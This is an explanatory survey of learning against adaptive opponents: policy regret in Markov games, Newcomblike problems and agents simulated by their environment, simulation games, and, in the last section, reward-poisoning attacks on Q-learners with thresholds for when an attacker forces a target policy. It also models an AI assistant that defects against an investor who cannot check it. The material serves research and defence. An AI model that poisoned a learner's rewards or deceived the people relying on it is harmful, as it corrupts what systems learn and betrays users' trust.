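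Suppose a government can tax income at 10%, 20% or 30%, and that 100%, 90% or 50% of taxable income, respectively, stays in the state. For every 100 units of original income, it collects 10, 18 or 15 units a year. A government that keeps the rate at 30% has zero external regret, because a lower rate on the 50 units that stayed would have collected less. Its policy regret is 3 units a year, because if it had kept the rate at 20%, 90 units would have stayed and it would have collected 18.

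In a zero-sum game, where the follower's best response minimizes the leader's payoff, the benchmark is the value of the Nash equilibrium. In the box game this value is 0.5, which the leader gets by choosing with a fair coin. Algorithms with regret of order √*T* against this benchmark exist for zero-sum Markov games.

If the learner has a small number *N* of policies, it can run a bandit algorithm with each policy as an arm. Against a stationary opponent with *m* = 1, its regret is of order *H*√(*TN*). But *N* grows very fast in games with several steps. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are 2^20 deterministic Markov policies, over a million. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's third theorem shows that this dependence on *N* is unavoidable in general, because some stationary opponent with *m* = 1 forces policy regret of order min{*T*, *N*}.

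The opponent in the proof works like a combination lock. The game passes through the same sequence of states whatever the players do, and the learner gets a reward only if the opponent chooses a particular action at the last step. The opponent chooses that action only if the learner's policy is exactly π*, which the learner can't identify in advance. A policy that differs from π* in a single state gets no reward, so the learner can't tell that it was close and may have to try every policy.

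This lock also depends on the opponent having access to the learner's policy. The game visits only one state per step, so an opponent that saw only the learner's actions could distinguish at most 2^4 = 16 kinds of behaviour in the example above. The opponent in the proof also responds to what the learner would have done in states the game never visits. A server that compares a hash of the agent's program with a stored value would behave in much the same way. Most followers with ordinary preferences are probably easier to learn, since the theorem shows only that some stationary opponents are very hard to learn.

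### Similar responses to similar policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora address this problem by requiring the opponent to be *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way in that state and step. For an opponent with a longer memory, the condition applies to sequences of *m* policies. The lock violates it, because changing the learner's policy in one state changes the opponent's action in another.

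Consistency greatly reduces what the learner has to find out about the opponent. With deterministic policies, it needs one response distribution for each combination of step, state and its own action, which is 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 distributions in the example with a million policies. What it learns under one policy also applies to every other policy that takes the same action at the same step and state.

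For *m* = 1, the proposed algorithm counts how often each state follows each pair of actions, and keeps a set of response distributions that fit the opponent's observed moves. Before each episode it computes the highest value that every policy could plausibly have, given these data, and plays the policy with the highest figure. If the policy does well, the learner loses little. If it does badly, the learner gets data that lower the estimate. With *B* actions for the opponent, policy regret is at most of order

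*H*³*S*²*AB* + √(*H*⁵*SA*²*BT*),

up to logarithmic factors. For large *T* this is worse than the known lower bound for an ordinary decision process by a factor of *H*√(*AB*), mostly because the learner also has to learn the opponent's moves.

When *m* is larger than 1, the opponent is still responding partly to the old policy just after a change, so the second algorithm changes policy rarely. It runs in on the order of log log *T* phases. In each phase it picks policies likely to reach the state-action combinations it still needs to explore. It plays each of them for *m* − 1 episodes without recording anything, until the opponent's memory contains only that policy, and then collects data. At the end of the phase it discards the policies that look clearly worse than the best. Regret is again of order √*T*, which is better than the *T*^(2/3) of the block method, though that method also had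 to allow for opponents whose rule changes.

The bound for this second algorithm also grows with 1/√*d**, where *d** is the smallest positive probability that any policy has of reaching any state and action. If *d** is 1 in 10,000, the main term of the bound is 100 times larger than it would be with *d** = 1. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on *d** is necessary but could not prove it.

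They argue that a self-interested opponent would be consistent, since arbitrary responses gain it nothing. That is convincing for a single decision, but less so for an opponent that plans ahead. A driver deciding whether to pull out at a junction may care whether an autonomous car will brake 50 metres further on. The driver would then respond differently at the junction to two driving policies that agree there but differ later, which consistency does not allow. A follower that best responds over several steps is stationary, but it can easily be inconsistent. The algorithms tolerate small violations, with an additional loss that grows in proportion to *T*.

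| Opponent | How it fits the conditions |
|---|---|
| Households that respond to this year's tax rate | Meets all three, as long as their circumstances don't change |
| A rival program retrained from scratch against the agent's last 20 policies | Bounded memory; stationary if the training method is fixed and repeatable; consistent only if it treats each situation separately |
| A driver who anticipates the car's later behaviour | Bounded memory and roughly stationary, but not consistent |
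| A server that checks a hash of the agent's program | Bounded memory and stationary, but not consistent |
| A service that bans a customer for good | Unbounded memory |

The guarantees also depend on which policies the learner is compared with. Nguyen-Tang and Arora compare it with deterministic policies. In the box game against a policy-reading foe, every deterministic policy earns 0, so a learner that earns 0 has no policy regret by this standard, even though a fair coin would have earned 0.5. They note that their results extend to other policy sets that are not too large. In the box game, it would be enough to add policies that open A with probability 0.1, 0.2 and so on, since these include the fair coin.

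### When the learner sees only part of the game

These results apply to games small enough to list every state, where the learner sees both the state and the opponent's moves. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) relaxes the requirement that every state can be listed. It gives policy regret of order √*T* for a wide class of large problems with limited *Eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of times a learner can make a large prediction error even though its model fits all its earlier data.

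*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* relaxes the second restriction. At each step, the learner and the opponent each get a separate partial signal about a hidden state, and the learner does not see the opponent's actions. A self-driving car, for example, cannot see everything that other drivers see. The opponent still has bounded memory and follows a fixed rule. The learner's observations over a short run of steps must also contain enough information to distinguish between candidate models of the world.

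A smoothness condition replaces consistency. For any two of the learner's policies, the opponent's responses at a given step may differ by at most a constant *L* times the difference between the actions it would expect from the learner at that step under each policy. In the box game, the foes of Ortega and Legg satisfy this with *L* equal to half the size of β. The all-powerful foe doesn't, because it moves the whole reward from one box to the other when *p* crosses one half. Some condition of this kind is necessary. The paper cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which policy regret cannot be sublinear without one, even though the opponent is stationary and has bounded memory. The condition is local, so it still excludes an opponent whose current response depends on the learner's later behaviour.

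Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm has policy regret of at most

*H*√(β̄ *d*_E *T*) + *mH* log *T*,

where *d*_E is the Eluder dimension and β̄ reflects how many models the learner has to consider. The matching lower bound is √(*d*_E *T*), so the rate is the best possible in *T* and *d*_E, while the exact dependence on *H* and *m* remains open. The lower bound uses an ordinary bandit problem with an opponent that always makes the same move. Compared with the 2024 result for longer memories, the bound no longer contains *d**, but the analysis assumes that no possible course of an episode has a vanishingly small probability.

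The algorithm commits to one policy at a time, for up to 2, 4, 8, 16 episodes and so on. It chooses the most promising policy under any model that fits the data so far, lets the opponent settle for *m* − 1 episodes, and records what happens next. If the new data contradict the optimistic model, it ends the period early. Without this test, a learner on the same schedule can lose at least a quarter of a unit of reward per episode forever, even in a game that meets every condition.

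The paper also covers opponents whose memory fades. They respond to a running average of the learner's policies, which gives weight γ to the past average and 1 − γ to the current policy. After each policy change, the learner needs to wait about log(2*T*)/(1 − γ) episodes for this average to settle, where *T* is the total number of episodes. With γ = 0.9 and *T* = 10,000, the wait is about 100 episodes.

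In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, the learner chose among six fixed rules for classifying images and saw each image only as one of 16 coarse categories. A simulated opponent looked at the last four rules the learner had used and showed it more of the digits that those rules tended to get wrong. Over 16,384 episodes, the algorithm had a policy regret of about 207 correct answers, compared with 1,844 for the same algorithm without the early-ending test and 4,097 for choosing rules at random. A simple learner that picked a random rule in 10% of episodes and otherwise used its best rule so far had a regret of 987.

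The simulation was designed to penalise frequent switching, so the learner lost an extra 0.15 whenever the last four rules were not all the same. If the simple learner otherwise kept to one rule, its random choices would trigger this penalty in about 29% of episodes, which would account for roughly 720 of the 987 lost answers. The comparison shows that patience helps against an opponent that needs time to settle, but the size of the advantage depends on the penalty.

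### What the guarantees leave out

None of these algorithms is practical for large problems. The 2024 algorithms choose the most optimistic policy by searching an exponentially large set of policies. In the partially observable case, planning is hard even for a learner that already knows the model. The bound for small games with listed states also grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner needs to tell models apart. The algorithm for longer memories requires an upper limit on *m*, which a learner facing an unfamiliar opponent may not have.

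For learners that cannot see the opponent's moves, some of the theory uses a less demanding benchmark, the reward at the Nash equilibrium. *Online Learning For Uninformed Markov Games* proposes a stricter measure, *empirical Nash-value regret*, which reduces to external regret when the opponent never changes policy. None of these benchmarks accounts for how the opponent would have responded if the learner had used a different policy.

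Policy regret can also understate how much more a learner could have earned, because it compares the learner only with policies that never change. Suppose an opponent always puts the reward in the box that the learner's previous policy was less likely to open. The best fixed policy opens each box with equal probability and earns 0.5 per episode on average. A learner that alternates between A and B finds the reward in every episode from the second on, so its policy regret over *T* episodes is about −*T*/2. A learner with zero policy regret would earn only about half as much.

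Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues address this with *repeated policy regret*, which allows the comparison strategy to respond to the history of play and to change over time. They also consider the usual bounded-memory assumption too restrictive for repeated games. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting forever, even though each remembers only one move. Without limits on memory, regret is linear in the worst case, so in place of bounded memory their results require players to respond similarly to similar histories.

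The opponents in this theory respond to policies or past actions, not to the rest of the learner's training state. The lower bounds allow an opponent to exploit a particular update rule, because the opponent is chosen after the learner. The √*T* guarantees hold even against an opponent designed with knowledge of the algorithm, if its responses meet the conditions. They don't cover an opponent that responds to the learner's value estimates, because such an opponent could respond differently to two learners with the same policies.

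## What changes when the environment can run a copy of the agent?

An environment that can run a copy of the agent can find out what the agent would do in a situation before the agent reaches it. Philosophers have discussed predictors of this kind since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

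*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's two opposing arguments. The first is that the predictor has most likely foreseen the agent's choice, so a one-boxer can expect $1,000,000 and a two-boxer only $1,000. The second is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Timing matters to this disagreement. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the agent needs ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, meets the problem many times and updates its policy between episodes, so what it learns affects later predictions. Whether it learns to one-box depends largely on whether the copy makes the same random draws as the agent.

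### Newcomblike decision processes

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, gave such problems a general form. A *Newcomblike decision process* is a Markov decision process with the policy π as an extra input:

next state ~ *T*(state, action, π), reward ~ *R*(state, action, next state, π).

Both functions are also defined for actions that π never takes, so the model specifies what an agent would get if it departed from its policy just once.

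The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its developer picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving. Once careful cars are common, other drivers learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment could measure only the value of careful actions, not the value of a careful policy that everyone knows about.

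Unlike the follower in a Stackelberg game, this environment does not have to respond in its own best interest. Bell and colleagues consider this an advantage because most people probably do not reason rationally about rare events such as car crashes.

### Why a value learner takes both boxes

Suppose the predictor runs a copy that has the agent's policy but makes its own random draws. If the policy one-boxes with probability *p*, the copy also one-boxes with probability *p*, so the opaque box is full with that probability whatever the real agent does. One-boxing therefore earns 1,000,000*p* on average, and two-boxing earns 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Averaged over both choices, the policy earns 1,000 + 999,000*p*.

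| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing at every *p*, yet the best policy is never to two-box. A value-based learner, such as the Q-learner from the box game, compares the two actions under its current policy and shifts towards the one with the higher value. As it shifts towards two-boxing, the values of both actions fall, but two-boxing is still worth more. If the learner settles on a policy, that policy is to always two-box, which earns 1,000 per episode.

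A learner that always two-boxes has no external regret, since the opaque box is empty in every episode, but its policy regret is 999,000 per episode.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest value available, given that the agent follows this policy. The idea comes from philosophical decision theory, where a ratifiable decision is one that still looks right once the agent has made it. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is ratifiable, but always one-boxing is not, because an agent following that policy would gain 1,000 by taking both boxes.

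The theorem applies to learners that satisfy two conditions. First, the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimated value must approach 1. Second, if the policy converges, the value estimates must approach the true values under the policy it converges to. Any policy such a learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. If that policy included an inferior action, its estimated value would eventually fall below that of a better action and the learner would stop choosing the inferior action, so the policy would not have been final.

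Q-learning meets the conditions if the learner never stops exploring, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment whose response changes smoothly with the policy. An environment that estimates the policy by sampling from copies meets the last requirement. If the learner stops exploring, the theorem gives only the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that stops exploring early enough can stay with one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing gives more reward.

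A ratifiable policy may be the best one or a very poor one, depending on the environment. In the philosophical puzzle Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. Surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0. If Death samples from the agent's policy, the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

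In a coordination game with the same kind of predictor, the agent earns 2 if it and its copy both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. This game has three ratifiable policies. Always choosing *a* earns 2, always choosing *b* earns 1, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 earns only 2/3 on average.

The loss can be much larger, as in a third example. Both actions carry a penalty of 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the probability of the first action, and the first action earns an extra 1. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the first action is better by 1 at every *p*, so a learner that converges must end up always choosing it and earning −24.

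### When learning never settles

If the environment responds smoothly to the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. For example, a Q-learner cannot converge in Death in Damascus. It keeps changing which city it prefers, just as it kept changing boxes against the opponent that read its policy, and it dies in nearly every episode.

*Softmax* learners can randomise more evenly. They choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and a "temperature" controls how strongly they favour higher-valued actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reached it reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

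Slow cooling doesn't always work. The Repellor Problem has three actions, and its only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. When a softmax learner comes close to that policy, its updates push it away. Bell and colleagues, who constructed the problem, prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

A more natural example may be rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that samples from the learner's own policy. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, the learners kept cycling through the moves. Those with a favourite action and a fixed exploration rate of 1% stayed with each move for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that even the long-run share of each move never settles for such learners, but they have not proved it.

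In Newcomb's problem, failing to settle on one action can help the learner. If a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 currently favours one-boxing and explores very rarely, the opaque box is almost always full. When the learner occasionally tries two-boxing, it earns 1,001,000, so its estimate for two-boxing eventually overtakes its estimate of 1,000,000 for one-boxing. The learner then switches to two-boxing, but so does the next copy, so the opaque box is empty and the reward is 1,000. The estimate for two-boxing drops to about 900,000, and the learner switches back. It then needs to try two-boxing with a full box about 44 more times before the estimate for two-boxing overtakes again.

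This learner one-boxes in the great majority of episodes and earns close to 1,000,000, although its policy never converges. This outcome is consistent with the conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run action frequencies. The theorem limits where a learner can settle but does not predict what every learner will earn.

However, a learner that starts out two-boxing can be stuck for a long time. It discovers the larger prize only in an episode where it and the copy both one-box by chance. If each does so 0.5% of the time, this happens once in 40,000 episodes on average.

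### Valuing policies instead of actions

A learner can avoid the trap by assigning values to whole policies. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that scores a list of candidate policies and follows the best one. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, where the predictor read the agent's policy, and they varied the predictor's accuracy. The agent one-boxed whenever the accuracy was above 0.55, which is the correct threshold for these prizes. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5005 for the traditional prizes, so one-boxing can be the better policy even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

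The experiment tested planning rather than learning, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. A bandit algorithm with one arm per policy could learn to one-box from rewards alone, though this is practical only when there are few policies.

### Sharing the random seed

Now suppose the copy also has the agent's random seed and uses it in the same way. The copy then makes the same choice as the agent in every episode, even when the agent explores at random. The opaque box is therefore full whenever the agent one-boxes, for a reward of 1,000,000, and empty whenever it two-boxes, for a reward of 1,000. These values do not depend on *p*, so an ordinary Q-learner that explores enough will learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is a regular Markov decision process, because the reward depends only on the action.

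The seed matters because the agent estimates an action's value by averaging over the episodes in which it took that action. When the copy makes separate draws, the agent's action under a fixed policy is independent of whether the box is full. With a shared seed, the contents of the box always match the action, so each estimate averages only over episodes with that match.

One-boxing can have the higher value even if the copy shares the agent's seed only occasionally. If the copy uses the agent's seed in a fraction *s* of episodes and separate draws in the rest, the agent finds a full box with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*p* when it one-boxes and (1 − *s*)*p* when it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*s* − 1,000 more than two-boxing, which is positive if *s* is above 0.001. A learner that could estimate the values precisely would favour one-boxing even if the copy shared its seed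 in only one episode in 500. In the box game, by contrast, a foe with the agent's seed keeps the agent's payoff at zero.

Two programs given the same seed can still make different choices. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, warn that if the agent and its simulation draw from one shared generator, each query advances the generator, so the simulated action may differ from the real one. They suggest giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only when the policy trains. Alexander and colleagues let every copy read from the same fixed list of random numbers.

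An agent can use physical randomness to keep a copy from reliably matching its choice. *Cheating Omega*, a forum post named after the predictor in many versions of the puzzle, notes that a predictor can reproduce a pseudorandom sequence but not the output of a hardware source. It puts the average gain from using such a source at $500 over always one-boxing. This assumes that the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. The agent could then one-box just over half the time, always find the box full, and collect the extra $1,000 in almost half the episodes.

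### Histories that never happened

The predictor in a Newcomblike decision process can determine what the agent's current policy would do in any state. The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues can also determine what the agent would do after a completely different past, even one that includes actions it would never take.

One of their examples is the Tempting Button. At each step the agent sees a button with probability 25%. If there is a button, pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and the agent gets −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't.

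An agent that pushes a fraction *r* of the buttons gets an average reward of 0.5 − *r* per step, so the best policy is never to push. But whenever a button appears, pushing it gives a reward 2 higher than leaving it alone, and nothing in the agent's observations connects this choice with the losses in the rooms without a button. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.449 per step, its neural network version DQN −0.467, and A2C −0.498. PPO, which adjusts its policy directly in small steps, did best with −0.242. An agent that pushed each button with probability 0.5 would have averaged 0, better than all four.

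Alexander and colleagues argue that good performance across many such environments requires self-reflection, meaning acting partly on the basis of one's own hypothetical behaviour. They compare these environments to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players may look inside without penalty, and those who do have an advantage. The rules of an extended environment depend on the agent itself, so an agent that examines itself should have a similar advantage.

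"Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning" measures an agent's self-reflection by adding up its total reward in each extended environment, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. Nobody can compute this measure exactly, and it depends on the programming language used to define "short". The argument that doing well requires self-reflection also applies only to the average across environments. An agent can do well in any single environment without self-reflection, as a program that never pushes the button does in the Tempting Button.

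### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification to existing agents called the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether its own policy would have produced the past actions in its history. If so, it acts as usual; otherwise, it repeats its first action from then on. Its real history always passes, so only its simulated copies can fail the check, and in an ordinary environment the modified agent behaves exactly like the original.

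An environment that rewards the agent for ignoring rewards shows why the reality check might help. The environment trains a copy of the agent on the agent's history with every reward changed to zero. The agent gets 1 if its action matches the copy's and −1 if it doesn't. A normal Q-learner has trouble predicting the copy's choices because the copy learns from different data. With the reality check, the copy eventually finds an action in the altered history that it would not have taken, and from then on it repeats one fixed action. The environment then rewards only that action, which is easy to learn.

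In the experiments, DQN and PPO had to balance a pole on a moving cart while also choosing an extra action at each step. A wrong extra action brought a penalty. The right one was whatever the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero, in one test, or if its learning rate had been halved, in the other. Each agent played 10,000 episodes with and without the reality check, and Alexander and colleagues repeated everything with ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved the performance of both agents in both tests.

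This probably does not make an agent more self-reflective in any ordinary sense. The modified agent still learns from rewards, and it does better because its copies have become predictable. The reality check also makes no difference in the Tempting Button, where the environment alters only the latest observation. Every past action in the simulated history is therefore one the agent would have taken, so the copy never freezes.

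The computation needed to run copies of the agent varies a lot between environments. To test whether an agent ignores rewards, the environment needs only one copy, which it trains alongside the agent. Another environment rewards the agent for acting as if its history had run backwards. Each new step goes at the start of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a new copy from scratch every time. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 50 million training steps for the copies alone.

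### Pseudo-visibility

Alexander and Pedersen describe a possible use in video games. A *pseudo-visible* player is one that computer-controlled characters can see but have learned to ignore. During training, the environment erases the player from a character's view and runs the character's policy on the edited view. If the resulting action differs from the one the character took, the character receives a penalty. A guard might then ignore a pseudo-visible player until the player gets close to the treasure, when losing the treasure would be worse than the penalty for reacting.

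This kind of training could also have unintended results. Alexander and Pedersen imagine one soldier pointing at the player and accepting the penalty, while the other soldiers open fire. The others are not penalized, because they would have fired in the same direction if the player had been invisible and their comrade had still been pointing. To make the penalties easier to learn, Alexander and Pedersen propose adding to each observation the action the character would take without the player. They support the proposal with an informal argument and report no experiment.

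### Simulation as a strategic choice

The predictors described so far follow a fixed rule and give up no payoff to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a predictor that has its own interests and must decide whether a prediction is worthwhile. In its *simulation games*, one player may give up an amount *c* of payoff to learn the other's exact action, including the result of any random draw, and then plays the best response to it.

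Their main example is an investor with $100,000 who is considering a company's AI assistant. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. She can also walk away, or pay to simulate the AI and trust it only if it is going to cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with the investor's payoff first:

| Investor's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
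|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate first | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Without simulation, the company does better by defecting whenever the investor trusts it, so she walks away and both get nothing. Even when she can simulate the AI, full cooperation is unstable. If the AI always cooperated, the investor would save the cost of simulating and trust it without checking, and the company would be tempted to make it defect.

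In equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other has no reason to change. Simulating instead of trusting blindly saves the investor 100 whenever the AI defects, so she is indifferent between the two when the AI defects with probability *c*/100. The company gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company gets 150 when the investor trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 1/6. With *c* = 7, the AI defects 7% of the time, and the investor simulates five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

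When simulation is cheaper, the AI defects less often, but the investor still simulates five times out of six, because that figure depends only on the company's payoffs. Her average gain is 25 − 1.25*c*, which falls to zero at *c* = 20, and above that cost this equilibrium disappears. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away without simulating, still exists at any positive cost. At *c* = 7 it requires the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, because otherwise she would gain by simulating.

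### Who gains from simulation

When lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for all such games except some with ties. Other games can turn out differently. In the table, the simulator's payoff comes first, and the last column assumes that simulating reduces that payoff very little.

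| Game | Equilibrium payoffs without simulation | Equilibrium payoffs with cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investor and AI | 0, 0 | Close to 25, 25 |
| Guess the other player's number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | Close to 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | Close to 1, 2 is also possible |
| Joint project with a password | 100, 100 | The project does not go ahead |

In the guessing game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so simulation can only help the simulator. In the commitment game, having the option to simulate can hurt the simulator, even when using it is free and voluntary. The simulated player has a move that is better for it whatever the simulator does, and without simulation the simulator takes advantage of this. But if the simulator is going to respond to the simulated player's actual move, that player can choose a different move and force a response that suits it better.

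Simulation harms both players in the password game. Two partners can each earn 100 from a business, and the first then protects its share with a four-letter password. Guessing the password is normally hopeless because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess carries a heavy penalty. If the second partner could simulate the first's choice of password, it would know the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

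### Keeping the random draw private

The simulator in these games learns the result of every random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that it learns only the probabilities. This protects the password, because the simulator learns that the choice is random but not which letters come up. The assumption also removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game.

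In the investor's case, the company could replace an AI that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. An investor who simulated it would still trust it, because her expected gain would still be positive. The company could keep lowering the rate until the AI cooperates only slightly more than 80% of the time. The company's average gain would then be about 50 instead of 25, and the investor's would be about zero. She would no longer recover the cost of simulating, so she would have no reason to simulate, and without simulation she would walk away. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of simulation cannot produce an equilibrium better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own and never wastes an opportunity to benefit both.

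Cooperation can return if the investor can trust the AI partly. In one example, full trust earns each side 20 if the AI cooperates and costs the investor 100 if it defects. Partial trust earns each side 10 but limits the investor's loss to 25. If the AI cooperated less than about 88% of the time, the investor would switch from full to partial trust, which would cost the company more than it gained from the extra defection. The company therefore has the AI cooperate about 88% of the time. The investor's expected gain from full trust is then about 5.9, which more than covers a simulation that costs 2.

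In the resulting equilibrium, the company mostly supplies the 88% AI and occasionally one that always defects, while the investor sometimes simulates the AI and otherwise trusts it partly without checking. Both gain. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that determining whether simulation will help is NP-hard, so there is no quick way to tell in general.

### Agents that may be in a simulation

Simulation games assume that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from reality, or at least cannot act on the difference. They also assume that the company deploys the same program the investor examined, though the company might supply false source code or change the program afterwards.

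Knowing that they might be in a simulation can give both agents a reason to cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it for real. A single simulation is not enough to make them cooperate, because agents that have just watched one know that they are in the real game, where defecting gives a higher payoff and can no longer affect what the other agent sees.

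The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on. To keep the chain finite, each attempt to start another simulation fails with a small probability, such as 1%. This gives an average of 99 simulated games for every real one, and an agent cannot tell which game it is in. If each agent defects whenever it has seen the other defect, an agent can expect to lose by defecting, because defection benefits it only in the real game, while in a simulation it ends cooperation in every game above.

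Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without a fixed end, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Unfair equilibria also become possible. For example, one agent could force the other to accept a one-sided defection whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

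## What does an attacker gain by watching a learner's values during training?

Many learners get their rewards from people. A recommendation system may count clicks or purchases, and a chatbot may score its users' reactions, so anyone who can fake these signals can influence what the system learns. *Reward poisoning* means changing a learner's rewards so that it learns what the attacker wants. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists tampering with the learner's actions and tampering with the environment's transitions as related attacks. An opponent may also steer a learner through ordinary play, without falsifying anything.

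An attacker who sees the learner's value estimates can adjust each false reward to the current estimates. This makes some attacks much faster, but others succeed without observing the learner.

### Q-learning under attack

The Q-learner in the box game made a single decision per episode. With several states, Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state, and each update also counts the value of the next state:

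new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate).

As before, α is the learning rate. The discount factor is γ, and the exploration rate is ε.

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper sits between the environment and the learner. It knows the environment's probabilities and the learner's algorithm, but not the learner's future random draws. At every step it sees the learner's whole table of values, the state, the action, the next state and the true reward, and it may then raise or lower the reward by at most Δ. The attacker's target policy prescribes actions in some or all states. The attacker tries to minimise the number of steps at which the learner's table still favours an unwanted action in at least one of those states, regardless of the size of the reward changes.

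A *non-adaptive* attacker bases each change to the reward only on the state, the action and the next state. In effect, it replaces the reward function with a fixed, false one. An *adaptive* attacker also uses the learner's table of values, so it can respond differently to the same move at different points in training.

### How large the changes must be

If the learning rate shrinks suitably over time, an attacker can push the estimates only so far. Zhang and colleagues prove that every estimate eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value, whatever the attacker does. Call the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up in a state the *gap*, and call the amount by which the target action falls short of the best action the *shortfall*. Three conditions follow:

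- The learner ends up with the correct policy if Δ < ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap in any state.
- The attacker cannot enforce its target for good if Δ < ½(1 − γ) × the largest shortfall in any state.
- Some attack succeeds if Δ > ½(1 + γ) × the largest shortfall in any target state.

Suppose a single state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing the good action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing the bad action once and the good one from then on is worth 9. The gap is therefore 1, and the shortfall is also 1 if the attacker wants the learner to choose the bad action. The learner is safe if Δ is below 0.05, and an attack is sure to work if Δ is above 0.95.

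If the attacker always subtracts Δ from the good action's reward and adds Δ to the bad one's, the bad action has the higher reward once Δ exceeds 0.5. Below 0.5, no attack can permanently reverse the learner's preference, even if the attacker sees the whole table, because both actions lead to the same future and the good one always gives the higher immediate reward. The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 are therefore sufficient conditions that leave the wide range between them undecided.

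Both are loose. Under the theorem, each estimate can drift by up to 0.5 when Δ = 0.05, and the safety condition allows for one estimate being at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom. In this example, the two largely move together because most of each estimate is the value of the same future. The other is loose because the attack that Zhang and colleagues construct changes one reward more than necessary. It makes the two values meet halfway, at 9.5, by raising the bad action's reward by 0.95 and lowering the good action's by only 0.05. Splitting the change evenly takes 0.5 each.

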